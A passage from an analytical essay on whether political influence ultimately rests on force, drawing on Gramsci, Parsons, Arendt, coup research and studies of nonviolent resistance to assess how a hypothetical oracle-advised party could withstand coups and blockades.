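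Critics reply that realists count weapons but overlook what the weapons achieve. The E-IR chapter notes that the United States defeated Saddam Hussein's regime in 2003 at enormous cost and then failed to restore peace in the region. *Grand strategy* (2025), from the American think tank Defense Priorities, similarly argues that the United States has repeatedly been unable to turn overwhelming military superiority into political success. It cites a 1993 exchange in which Madeleine Albright, later Secretary of State, asked General Colin Powell what the point was of having such a superb military if they could not use it.

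The Iraq war is good evidence that force does not reliably create the order its users want. But it is not evidence that a ruler can do without force, since force did remove Saddam Hussein from power. This difference counts against the advised party, because its rivals could remove it in a coup even if they then governed badly and won no one's admiration.

### What theorists of consent concede

Gramsci is the thinker we would most expect to have a theory of rule without force. He led Italy's Communist party until Mussolini's government imprisoned him in 1926, and he wrote his notebooks in prison. *A (Liberal) Sheep in (Marxist) Wolf's Clothing* (Pass, 2019) reconstructs the question behind them, which was why workers kept supporting a political system that, as Gramsci saw it, worked against their interests.

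Part of his answer was that schools, churches, newspapers and clubs spread a view of the world in which the existing order seemed natural. In the West, he wrote, the state was only an "outer ditch", and behind it stood the fortresses of civil society, meaning the associations and institutions outside government. Revolutionaries would have to win a long struggle over ideas and build alliances with other classes before they could seize the state.

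Gramsci thought that hegemony was backed by force, though some readers took him to mean that it was consent alone. His formula for the state was "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion." He borrowed Machiavelli's image of the centaur, half animal and half human, to describe a "dual perspective" of force and consent, which Jackson (2018), in *Violence and Civilization*, calls the basis of Gramsci's thinking about violence. According to Pass, Gramsci thought that the state coerces groups that do not consent and keeps coercion ready for the whole of society, including its allies, for times when "spontaneous consent fades away." He thought that the balance of military forces was directly decisive from time to time. He also noted that even free markets had been introduced through legislation and coercion.

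The Nation's *Perry Anderson’s Long Goodbye* also points out that those who lead by consent always have to make some concession to those they lead. An oracle might find the smallest concession that would satisfy each group. But if keeping everyone content takes more than the party it advises can give, that party needs some other way to deal with those it disappoints.

In *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci*, the British Marxist historian Perry Anderson (1976) asked how coercion and consent fit together. He published the essay when large Communist parties in southern Europe seemed about to enter government through elections, and many of their supporters cited Gramsci. Anderson found three inconsistent accounts of the state in Gramsci's notebooks. In the one he considered predominant, coercion belongs to the state and consent to civil society. Anyone who took this division literally could conclude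 that socialists only had to win the cultural argument to gain power peacefully through parliament.

Anderson thought this conclusion was wrong and probably not what Gramsci had intended. He argued that consent is the most visible basis of power in a parliamentary democracy, but that the state's monopoly of violence supports it in the background. In a crisis, power moves from representative institutions such as parliament and the press to repressive ones such as the army and the police. Anderson compared this with a monetary crash, in which people who have traded in paper for years suddenly want gold.

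Anderson's critics have mostly attacked his reading of Gramsci. Pass argues that Gramsci separated the state from civil society only for analysis, and saw them as parts of one "integral state", with coercion and consent at work in both. Others object to how Anderson handled the text. Gramsci rewrote many of his notes, so a reader has to know which draft came first. In 1984 the Italian scholar Gianni Francioni showed that Anderson had treated a passage from early 1930 as the end point of Gramsci's thinking about hegemony, and later passages, from October 1930 and June 1932, as steps towards it. Frosini (2014), in *Gramsci’s ‘Non-contemporaneity’*, reports that Anderson's reading has had no credibility among Gramsci scholars in Italy since.

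Francioni's objection is a serious one about what Gramsci thought, but the order of the notebooks is not evidence of what happens to a government in a crisis. Pass's version of Gramsci doesn't support the idea of rule by consent alone either, since it puts coercion in more places than Anderson's did. Both sides can also cite a 1933 prison conversation in which Gramsci told a fellow inmate that the working class would need a military-type organisation to take power.

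In a 2017 review of two of Anderson's books for the London Review of Books, the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck wrote that no hegemony has ever lasted without coercion. He also rejected Weber's emphasis on legitimacy, because he thought regimes are stable when they can replace legitimacy with coercion.

The historical statement is hard to use as evidence because every state has police. Without a state that lacks them for comparison, we cannot tell how much a state's dominance depends on them. Streeck's view of legitimacy faces David Hume's objection that even a ruler who commands by force must lead his own soldiers by opinion.

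Streeck's most interesting case is Germany's position in the European Union. A German invasion of Italy or France is unimaginable, and Germany's strongest instrument is a hard currency, backed at times by threats to halt subsidies. Streeck judged that this produced political deadlock and that leadership by moral superiority was utopian. But Germany's partners had pushed it into the currency union, and their economic interests differed from Germany's. The deadlock may have come from this conflict of interests, and a stronger German army would probably not have resolved it. Germany also had American military protection, so its influence had borrowed backing all along.

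### The gold in the vault

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch worked out the comparison between force and gold in more detail in the 1960s. Most of what follows about it comes from *Money and Power*, a 1971 article in which the political scientist David Baldwin explains the comparison and then argues against it.

Parsons thought that power circulates in a political system as money does in an economy. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects others to accept it from her. Similarly, citizens accept an official's decision because they expect others to treat it as binding. Under a gold standard, a holder who doubted a note could exchange it for metal at the bank. Parsons and Deutsch thought that force backs power in the same way. Governments hold it in reserve for a showdown, and knowing it is there gives people confidence the rest of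 the time.

The comparison is most interesting where Parsons extends it to banking. Suppose a banking system must keep 20% of its deposits in reserve. Someone deposits $10 million. The bank keeps $2 million and lends $8 million, which the borrowers spend and the recipients deposit again. The banks keep 20% of that and lend $6.4 million, and so on. At the end of the process

total deposits = $10 million / 0.2 = $50 million,

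with $40 million in loans and only the original $10 million in the vaults. Everyone can pay bills out of these accounts. But if all the depositors ask for their money on the same day, the banks can pay one dollar in five.

Parsons compared voting for a party, or joining it, to depositing money in a bank. Supporters do not say exactly how the leaders must use their support, so the leaders can commit it to many projects at once. This lets a government do far more than it could if it had to bargain for support on each decision, but it also means the government cannot meet all its obligations immediately. If people lose confidence, they may rush to withdraw their support, and the government may fall back on force as a bank falls back on gold.

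The reserve of force is limited too. In a city of a million people, the police might be able to deal with 30,000 offenders a day. If one person in a hundred ignores a curfew, the police can deal with all 10,000 of them. If one in ten ignores it, there are 100,000 offenders, and most will go unpunished. Each person who sees this has less reason to obey the next night. The curfew then fails because people expect to get away with breaking it, even though the police force is the same size.

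A realist who compares force to the gold behind paper money can say that a bank run shows what people want when they stop trusting paper. But gold ends a run only if people believe that there is enough of it or that others will stop asking for it. Banks with the same reserves can survive or fail depending on what their depositors expect. By this comparison, force matters in a crisis but may not be enough to end it, because the crisis is also a coordination problem.

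Baldwin thought that comparing force to gold was misleading, because money's value does not rest on gold. Parsons had said that one could trace the value of money either to the metal behind it or to confidence in the productivity of the economy, and had treated the first answer as incomplete. Baldwin replied that most economists would call that answer wrong. Gold had stopped being legal tender in the United States in 1933, and Americans could not legally pay a debt with it. Baldwin wrote that it would make more sense to say that dollars determine the value of gold.

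Gold's importance had also changed over time, so Baldwin asked which role of gold Parsons meant, in which monetary system and period. He thought the same question applied to force, because its role depends on social attitudes that vary by place and period. Political scientists had learned that power can rest on many things, including votes, wealth, skill and respect. The gold comparison tempted them to treat one of these as the source of the others.

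Events soon supported Baldwin's argument about money. His article appeared in August 1971, the month President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. Prices rose fast over the next decade, but people kept accepting dollars, as they still do.

A realist can answer in two ways. The first is to say that a modern currency rests on force more directly than gold did, because the state demands taxes in its own money and sends bailiffs to those who don't pay. This is partly right, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since governments with working tax offices have ruined their currencies by printing too much money. People also accept dollars in countries where no American official can collect a tax.

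The other answer is that force, unlike gold, can be used to attack the system it backs. Someone with a regiment can arrest the cabinet, but someone with a pile of gold cannot use it to abolish the currency. Paper money can therefore survive without gold, while a government without soldiers may face someone else's soldiers. Baldwin's argument refutes the idea that all political influence takes its value from force, but it does not show that influence is safe from force.

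In *`Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), the sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that Parsons had set aside most of what theorists of coercion care about. Giddens thought the main questions were how a society comes to share its values and how that agreement is maintained. If people trust an official because their grandparents' rebellion ended in a massacre, the trust is real, but force helped to produce it. Confidence in a government may therefore come partly from past violence, even when nobody now thinks about the army.

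### Military strength and other bargains

Baldwin argued more broadly that politics has no general-purpose currency. Even money has a limited domain, since an American quarter does not work in a French vending machine, and political resources are usually much more limited. A police officer can stop a car but cannot order the driver to change his religion. If the same is true of armies, military strength might decide wars but matter little elsewhere.

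Robert Art, an American political scientist, argued in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) that military power is more fungible, or usable for many purposes, than its critics allowed. He described two ways in which it affects other matters. In spillover, the effects of military power reach other areas. For instance, allies who feel safe under a common protector may be more willing to depend on each other for trade. In linkage, a state deliberately ties two issues together, as when a protector tells an ally that it will keep its troops there if the ally opens its markets.

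Art considered wealth and political skill more versatile than military power. This supports the optimistic view of the advised party, because its oracle supplies political skill.

In his 1999 reply, Baldwin asked how useful force is beyond war, for which purposes and at what cost, compared with money or diplomacy. He did not deny that it has some use there. Art defended his position in *Force and fungibility reconsidered* the same year. Baldwin seems right to ask for a comparison. A protector sometimes gets a better trade deal, but that does not show that protection was the cheapest way to get it, or that a richer but unarmed state would have done worse.

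Both arguments apply to the advised party. Linkage requires an ally who fears somebody else, and a party without soldiers has good reason to fear a coup. Suppose it asks a foreign power to protect it from one. Even if the party outwits every other negotiator, the guarantor can always demand concessions in return for its protection. Over the years, these could include control of the country's foreign policy, use of its ports and a say in who joins the cabinet. The party would stay in office but lose part of its power. Baldwin's argument implies that the guarantor's influence would also have limits. Its troops could deter a coup, but they would not win the party a budget vote or make a union accept lower wages.

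### Three claims that realists run together

The claim that influence rests on force in the end may mean that every act of influence depends on force, that force decides the outcome only when someone challenges the influence, or that social and political orders without force do not last because people who have force remove them. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

**Not every act of influence depends on force.** An engineer who shows a crowd the cracks in a building influences them without anyone using or threatening force. Influence can also outlast the armies of the people who exercise it. When the Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century, they kept the Ming dynasty's civil service examinations, although the Ming could no longer make anyone do so.

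A weaker version of the realist claim is that influence depends on force in the background, because nobody could campaign or teach in the middle of a civil war. This is mostly true, but it explains little, since campaigns also depend on food and electricity. In a settled democracy the police protect the advised party and its rivals alike, so the party's advantage must come from something else, such as better advice. On Dahl's measure, policing that stays the same whatever the party does adds nothing to its power.

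The background matters when it favours one side, as it favoured the landlord in Clear Fork Valley. So to judge whether a party's influence depends on force, we should ask whom the police would protect, and against whom.

The view that force decides only when someone challenges the influence is closer to the truth, and it fits what Gramsci and Anderson wrote about crises. But force can also matter before any challenge, as Waltz argued, because people who expect to lose a fight may never start one. And many challenges end without force. Parties lose elections and leave office, governments obey courts that have no army, and employers give in to strikes. In James Fearon's bargaining model, fighting wastes something that both sides could have shared, which suggests why rivals often prefer a settlement.

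The claim also risks becoming true by definition. If someone says that any dispute that ended peacefully was not a real challenge, no evidence can count against him. A better version is that force matters most when a challenger is willing to use it and can expect enough people to follow his orders. Better arguments may still help then, for example by persuading a general to stay out, but winning a debate will not free the party's imprisoned leaders.

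Even then, force can achieve only some things. Soldiers can take a ministry, a broadcasting station or a prisoner, but they cannot make citizens admire the new government. The advised party might therefore lose its offices but keep most of its supporters. It would still have influence, but dominance over many matters usually requires holding the offices too.

**People who have force remove orders that lack it.** This is a claim about what survives, and it can be true even if most influence has nothing to do with force. Suppose that each year there is a probability q that somebody uses force against an unprotected order and succeeds. If the years are independent, the probability that the order survives n years is

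S(n) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 2%, the order has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting fifty and a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. An observer who visited in any one year would probably see a peaceful society that seemed to prove the realists wrong. At 5%, the chance of lasting fifty years falls to about 8%.

The argument depends on q staying above zero, but it might not. The order may have nothing that armed people want, or its armed neighbours may prevent each other from taking it. The losses from an attack may outweigh the gains, or the attackers may not trust their own soldiers. Waltz himself observed that few states die, which counts against the view that the strong regularly eliminate the weak. France has nuclear weapons and Germany does not, yet France has not used them to get its way over the euro. Most weak states have some armed forces or an armed friend,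 so these examples do not refute the claim, but they do show that many rivals with the means to use force never try.

The size of q depends partly on the advised party's own success. Its opponents have a reason to wait for the next contest if the party sometimes loses, but not if it always wins. Always winning also makes its position more valuable to whoever seizes it. Its oracle could advise it to lose on purpose now and then, or to give rivals a secure share of offices and money. Either would reduce the danger by giving up some of the dominance that the rivals resent.

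## Does force in turn rest on opinion?

A colonel who wants to seize the ministries needs a few hundred armed people to follow his orders, and any of them could refuse. Realists warn that an armed rival can remove a party that relies on argument, but the rival must also persuade at least his own men. If force always depends on willing followers, the party might be able to protect itself by persuading those followers first.

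### Willing hands

A classic statement of this view is Étienne de La Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1552. He asked why a million people put up with a tyrant who has two eyes, two hands and one body, like anyone else. His answer was that the people themselves supply the rest of the tyrant's power, including the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. La Boétie asked them only to stop supporting the tyrant, not to attack him: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

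This would work if a whole nation refused to obey at the same moment, but a peasant who refuses alone loses his farm or his life. La Boétie wrote as if the nation had a single will, so he overlooked the difficulty of acting together, which keeps many tyrants in power.

Hume's claim in *Of the First Principles of Government* is narrower and harder to refute. He granted that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but thought such a ruler must have led his guards "like men, by their opinion." He used "opinion" to mean the beliefs that the government is useful and about as good as any that could easily replace it, that its rulers have a right to their power, and that people have a right to their property. He ranked self-interest, fear and affection below these beliefs because he thought those motives could not create a government's authority by themselves.

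Hume argues that one man can physically overpower only those near him. People who fear a distant tyrant must think that others will act for him, so his power rests partly on "the presumed opinion of others." That presumption can be wrong. One guard may strike a prisoner because he expects a second guard to report him if he doesn't, while the second does the same for the same reason. A regime could survive this way even if hardly any of its guards wanted it to. The argument therefore shows that force depends on what armed people believe about each other, which is different from consent.

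In *Reflections on Violence*, written after the student revolts of 1968, the German-American philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) used "power" for what people have when they act together, and "violence" for the use of implements to hurt or compel. She thought governments had always had far better weapons than rebels, but that this advantage lasted only while soldiers and police obeyed orders and were willing to use the weapons. In the Hungarian uprising of 1956, some of the weapons changed hands within hours. When protests shook France in 1968, President de Gaulle went at night to see General Massu and other commanders. Arendt thought he went to seek their support and won it by making concessions, since he could have stayed in Paris if orders had been enough.

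Arendt also wrote that power can never grow out of the barrel of a gun. This follows largely from her definitions. Officers who shot the advised party's leaders would not gain power in her sense, because nobody would have joined them freely. But the party would be gone, and the officers could still get people to pay taxes and stay indoors, which is power as Dahl defined it. Arendt accepted that violence can always destroy power, and wrote that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British.

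The American political scientist Gene Sharp tried to turn the idea into a technique for nonviolent struggle. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, he argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of many groups for their authority, staff, money and even means of punishment. Strikers, boycotters and mutineers can therefore cut off a ruler's power by withdrawing their cooperation. The Satyagraha Foundation's *The Technique of Nonviolent Action* describes the extreme case, in which soldiers mutiny, officials stop taking orders and the ruler "becomes simply another man", although his army's equipment is intact.

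According to *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Sharp's idea of consent covers passive acquiescence as well as active support. This makes the theory almost impossible to refute, since anyone who still obeys counts as consenting. It also groups officials who admire a ruler with those who obey out of fear, although the two behave differently when an armed rival appears. To predict what either will do, we need to know what they expect the people around them to do.

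### Two colonels

Suppose plotters order two colonels in the capital to seize the ministries of the advised party's government. The coup needs both colonels' battalions to succeed. If both obey, each gets a promotion, a payoff of 2. If only one obeys, he goes to prison for treason, a payoff of −8. A colonel who stays in barracks keeps his job, a payoff of 0.

| | Colonel B obeys the plotters | Colonel B stays in barracks |
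|---|---|---|
| **Colonel A obeys the plotters** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −8, B gets 0 |
| **Colonel A stays in barracks** | A gets 0, B gets −8 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither colonel would gain by changing his mind alone. Either both obey and the government falls, or both stay in barracks and nothing happens. The colonels have the same opinion of the advised party in both cases, and only their expectations differ.

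Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will obey. Then obeying is worth

2p − 8(1 − p) = 10p − 8

to A, and staying in barracks is worth 0. He obeys only if p is above 0.8. More generally, if success brings him a benefit b and failure costs him c, he obeys when

p > c / (b + c).

Persuasion can change either side of this inequality. If A rather likes the party, a successful coup may be worth only 0.5 to him, and he will act only if he is about 94% sure that B will join him. If he thinks the party is ruining the country, success may be worth 8, and a 50% chance is enough. A rumour that B has doubts lowers p without changing A's opinion of the party.

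Popularity with officers therefore protects the party less than one might expect. Even the colonel who rather likes the party will join a coup if he is 95% sure his colleague will. In an army with many battalions, a coup can also succeed without him, and the new rulers may punish him for staying out. An officer who would hate the result might then join because he thinks everyone else already has.

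The table also fits soldiers whose own government orders them to fire on a crowd, except that here a soldier who refuses alone is in trouble. Arendt's *On Violence* (1969), the book version of her essay, includes a report from Berkeley, where National Guardsmen faced unarmed students. One guardsman threw down his weapon and shouted that he couldn't stand it any more, and the authorities sent him for a psychiatric examination. If his whole unit had done the same, the authorities would have had to negotiate.

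People usually expect each other to keep obeying whoever is already giving the orders. This helps a sitting ruler, because a plotter has to get many people to change that expectation at about the same time. After a successful coup, it helps the plotters instead.

The economist Kaushik Basu applies this reasoning to law in general in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). A new statute does not change what anyone is physically able to do. Drivers slow down because they expect the police to fine them, and the police issue fines because they expect trouble from their superiors if they don't. On Basu's account, a law works by moving everyone's expectations from one stable pattern of behaviour to another, and it fails if the new pattern would not be stable. An election result can be understood in the same way. It gives every officer a reason to think that the others will obey the winner, but it loses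 this effect if the officers come to doubt each other, even if nobody disputes the count.

A colonel who obeys in the hope of promotion must believe that he will get it. In "The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State" (2008), the economist Roger Myerson studied leaders who recruit supporters by promising rewards after victory. Once a leader has won, he is tempted to break his promises. If his supporters cannot communicate with each other, he can cheat them one at a time, and since they can foresee this, few will join him. Myerson showed that a leader can recruit more support by making himself easier to remove. He can do this by setting up a court where his supporters meet, would learn that he had cheated one of them, and could bring him down together.

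The plotters have this problem, since the colonel must risk prison for a promise that nobody can enforce. An oracle could tell the party which earlier accomplices the plotters had abandoned, and the party could tell the colonel. But the army can doubt the party's promises for the same reason. Officers will trust its promises on pay and pensions more if they can punish it for breaking them, but officers who can punish a government can also overthrow it.

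### Who succeeds at coups

The fullest test of this picture on real coups is Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014). Singh, a political scientist, collected data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, mostly about seven attempts in Ghana. He saw a coup as a game in which officers may prefer different governments but would all rather end up on the same side than shoot at each other. He rejected the views that a coup is a small battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election among soldiers won by the more popular side.

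The historian Danny Orbach (2017) reviewed the book in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. He reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to keep themselves and their soldiers out of a lost cause, so they tried to work out who would win. This would explain why coups are rarely bloody and why plotters rush to the radio station. Singh would advise a plotter to spend little time on the air explaining his reasons and to announce that he has already won and the army is behind him, because this becomes true if enough officers believe it.

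Singh found that coup attempts by senior officers succeeded more often. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) uses newer data on 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017, and counts a coup as successful if the plotters held power for ten days. It defines elite officers as those who already belonged to the political leadership, such as chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas. They succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts. Everyone else, whom the dataset calls combat officers, succeeded in 29%.

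| Plotters | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 48% |

The distinction between combat officers' coups and elite coups depends more on political position than on rank. Albrecht and colleagues count Egypt's 1952 coup as a combat officers' coup, although a general took part, because its leader, Colonel Nasser, was a political outsider. They count his 1954 coup as an elite coup because by then he sat on the ruling junta.

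These figures fit the coordination theory, because a chief of staff can telephone every commander and tell each one that the others have agreed. But senior officers may also succeed more often because they control more troops and know more about the government's defences. They may also abandon plots that start badly before anybody notices, which would leave mainly the promising ones in the data. The gap in success rates alone is not enough to tell how much of it comes from expectations.

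The success rate of coups has varied over time. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts it at roughly half in the 1970s. Pew Research Center (2017) found that only a quarter of the 24 attempts so far that decade had succeeded. Coups then succeeded from 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among other places, so the lower rate did not last.

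The difference between elite and combat officers matters to the advised party because most of its danger comes from perhaps twenty people, who know each other and whose names are public. The party appoints many of them once it is in office, although armies have overthrown elected governments that had appointed their own commanders. It would learn little about those twenty from opinion polls. In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a political scientist admits to having wrongly relied on polls showing that Lesotho's citizens overwhelmingly rejected military rule when predicting that the country was unlikely to have another coup.

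### What the radio cannot do

Orbach thought Singh had gone too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. He pointed out that Singh's sample starts in 1950, which leaves out many European, Chinese and Japanese coups, and that seven of the eight case studies come from one country.

One of his counter-examples is the plot of 20 July 1944, when German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. For a few hours, officers elsewhere believed the plotters' claim that the whole army had joined. Then Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even sympathisers abandoned the plot. Both sides had assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow anyone against a living Hitler.

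In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers in occupying central Tokyo and murdered several political leaders. Army leaders were divided, and some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels. The emperor then ordered the army to put the revolt down, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard himself if his generals didn't act. After that, no senior officer could support the rebels, and the coup collapsed within days.

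These cases count against a theory in which beliefs about right play no part. But they fit the colonels' table well, because an officer's beliefs about his colleagues' loyalties affect what he expects them to do. Each Japanese general could expect the others to obey the emperor, so he could predict the outcome as soon as the emperor spoke. Legitimacy can protect a ruler even among officers who privately don't care about it, as long as they think the others do.

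Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is closer to the advised party's situation. The plotters seized the state broadcaster, as Singh would have recommended. But President Erdoğan was still free and spoke to the country through a mobile phone held up to a television camera. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party denounced the coup. The advised party would find it hard to get the same support from the opposition, because parties that had lost three elections in a row and expected to lose the fourth would be less eager to defend it.

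In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raised the further difficulty that in Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages and confused the senior officers, but loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. She also suggested that a plotter's announcement may be convincing only if the army already doubts the government. If so, opinion about the government matters before a coup starts, although it may hardly matter during it.

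### Moscow, August 1991

Rabinowitz called the Soviet coup of August 1991 the least likely case for Singh's theory, because it failed even though the senior officers supported it. Siegelbaum's *The August Coup* describes the plotters as eight highly placed officials. Imse's *Soviet Hard-liners Seize Power From Gorbachev* (1991) reports that they included the KGB, the Soviet security service, and top military and police officials. The plotters held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, sent tanks into Moscow and made the vice president acting president.

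Boris Yeltsin, whom Russian voters had elected president of their republic two months earlier, went to the parliament building, stood on a tank and called for resistance. He had no army, though a few tank crews came over to him. His supporters spread the word that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Orbach reports that, according to Singh, this was misinformation, since the plotters still had far more force. But the plotters came to believe that their troops would not obey, and they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The Defence Ministry ordered its troops out of the city on the third day. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Moscow curfew had ended a day after a military commandant imposed it.

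In terms of the table, Yeltsin's side lowered p. It did not need to convert the generals to democracy.

The case is limited as evidence for the advised party. The committee did not arrest Yeltsin on the first morning, and it left open many of the telephone lines and foreign broadcasts that carried his message. Its members were also unwilling to kill on a large scale, and we can't tell how much of their hesitation came from doubt about the troops and how much from reluctance to give the order. Three young men died in the streets. If the committee had been willing to accept three hundred deaths, its troops might have obeyed.

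Persuasion also did little for Gorbachev, the Soviet president. Siegelbaum notes that the coup's failure strengthened Yeltsin instead, and about four months later the Soviet Union collapsed. Soldiers had learned that other soldiers would follow Yeltsin rather than Gorbachev.

### Crowds and soldiers

Unarmed movements have also faced armies for longer than three days. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article and 2011 book by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. A campaign counted as nonviolent if it relied mainly on unarmed civilians who did not physically harm their opponents. It counted as a success if it reached its full stated goal within a limited time and its own activity contributed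 to the result.

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the difference mostly to the number of participants. More people can join a strike than a guerrilla band, and a large and varied crowd is likely to include relatives of police officers. In their 2008 article, they estimated that nonviolent campaigns in which security forces defected were 46 times more likely to succeed than those without defections. The multiplier must refer to odds, since 46 times even a 5% chance would exceed 100%. Success probably also causes defection, since the colonels' table implies that soldiers will change sides when they think a campaign is winning.

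Critics have concentrated on which campaigns the data include. Fabrice Lehoucq argued in a 2016 review, "Does Nonviolence Work?", that the record tends to miss peaceful movements that governments crushed early. Chenoweth and Stephan knew of this risk and limited their comparison to large campaigns, but that still leaves out movements that police broke up before they could grow. People may also choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak or reluctant to shoot. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for regime type and other differences, but no dataset records how willing a particular general was to fire on protesters.

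The line between violent and nonviolent campaigns is also blurred. Their book treats the first Palestinian intifada as largely nonviolent, although many people remember it for young men throwing stones at soldiers. In a 2018 article, Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots in which protesters without firearms used stones and petrol bombs often accompanied steps towards democracy. If they are right, some campaigns counted as nonviolent may have won partly by frightening people.

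The success rate has also fallen. In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% had since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8%. In 2022, Max Fisher used Chenoweth's data to report in the New York Times that the success rate of mass protest movements had dropped to about one in six.

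Chenoweth suggested several reasons why nonviolent campaigns had become less successful. Average participation at a campaign's peak had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Movements relied more on marches, which hurt a government less than strikes do, and governments had learned to divide and discredit them. Armed rebels also did worse, so part of the explanation is probably that governments got better at keeping their own forces loyal.

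This helps the advised party while it commands the police, but becomes a handicap once the plotters are in the ministries and the party's supporters have to remove them.

### Forces that go on obeying

La Boétie made an exception for nations that obeyed because they had lost a war, as Athens did under the Thirty Tyrants, and did not blame them. Local opinion has less influence on foreign soldiers, who expect to go home, don't depend on the local population for pay or promotion, and often can't read its leaflets. Arendt saw the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a nearly pure contest between violence and the power of a united people. She thought an occupier would still look for local collaborators, because ruling without them is very difficult. But the occupied government has already lost its position by the time those difficulties matter.

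A ruler can get some of the same advantage at home by choosing his soldiers carefully. Bahrain's Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population and had long kept Shia citizens out of most of the security forces, while recruiting Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan and elsewhere. In 2011 more than 6% of Bahrain's people joined protests, by Chenoweth's count. Chenoweth had once found that every earlier movement that reached 3.5% of the population had succeeded. But there were few defections in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 troops and police to guard key sites, and the protests failed.

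In Syria, many Sunni conscripts deserted after 2011, but units led by members of President Assad's own Alawite minority mostly held together. Their officers feared what would happen to their families if he fell, which, in the table's terms, made a failed defence worse for them. With Russian and Iranian help, these units kept Assad in power for thirteen years. In late 2024, a rebel offensive took Aleppo, soldiers across the country stopped expecting each other to fight, and the regime fell in under two weeks. Choosing Alawites to lead units had kept the army obedient for longer, but its obedience still depended on what soldiers expected of each other.

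Patronage works in a similar way. In the third part of his discourse, La Boétie described how five or six men around a tyrant share in his plunder, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those, until as many people gain from tyranny as would like to be free. Such people are hard to persuade, since they'd lose their living if the tyrant fell. But La Boétie also noted that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them, and that tyrants often ruined their favourites. This is Myerson's credibility problem again, because people who support a ruler for the plunder have reason to change sides when somebody makes a better promise.

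A ruler can also survive if some people refuse his orders, as long as he can replace them. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the demonstrators in Beijing. He went to prison, and another commander led his troops into the city in a crackdown that killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more.

Force depends on fewer people's opinions when fewer people are needed to use it. Someone who needs ten thousand riflemen has to worry about what all of them think, while someone who needs only forty pilots can choose them individually and promise each a house. Arendt thought that only robot soldiers, controlled by one man with a push-button, could remove the human factor altogether.

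### What persuasion has to do, and by when

To stop a coup by its own army, the advised party needs enough of the officers the plotters depend on to believe that the others will stay in barracks. It doesn't need the love of the country or even of the army. Sometimes changing very few minds is enough. In a simple example, ten commanders receive the plotters' order. The boldest will move whatever the others do, another will move once one has, another once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for all nine. All ten end up on the streets. But if someone persuades only the commander who was waiting for one colleague to wait for two, the boldest moves alone and the other nine stay in barracks. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the original version of this example, about a riot, in 1978.

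If the party knew each commander's threshold, it would know exactly whom to visit. But officers hide their thresholds, especially from the government, and a plotter could later talk a commander out of his new caution. The message also has to be public among the commanders. If the party writes privately to ten of them, each knows only about his own letter. He needs to know that the other nine have had the message and that they know he has had it. Governments can achieve this with a broadcast, a parade or a meeting at which commanders declare their loyalty in front of each other.

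The time available for persuasion depends on the attack. The German plot of 1944 and the Turkish coup of 2016 were decided within a day, and the Moscow coup within three. Once troops are moving, there are only a few hours to persuade anyone, and the people who would do it may already be under arrest. Most of the work therefore has to be done in the months or years beforehand, through appointments, promises the officers can enforce, and an agreed list of people who can speak for the government if its leaders disappear. An arrest by a friendly prosecutor takes longer, because judges and jailers have to cooperate for weeks, which leaves time to appeal to each of them more than once.

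If the army doesn't stop the coup, the party's supporters can still try to reverse it, but that would probably take longer. Chenoweth and Stephan found that the average nonviolent campaign lasted about three years. In a country of 20 million people, a campaign would need 700,000 participants at its peak to reach 3.5% of the population, and the recent record suggests that most campaigns fall well short of that share.

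The foreign blockade is the hardest of the three attacks to stop by persuasion. The crowd cannot reach the sailors, the sailors' families are safe at home, and any officer who refused an order would expect the next ship's captain to obey it. Before supplies ran out, the party would have to persuade the hostile government, or the voters and allies that government depends on, to call the ships back. Members of the International Energy Agency must keep oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, so the party might have about three months before fuel ran out.

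## When do beaten rivals accept the result instead of using force?

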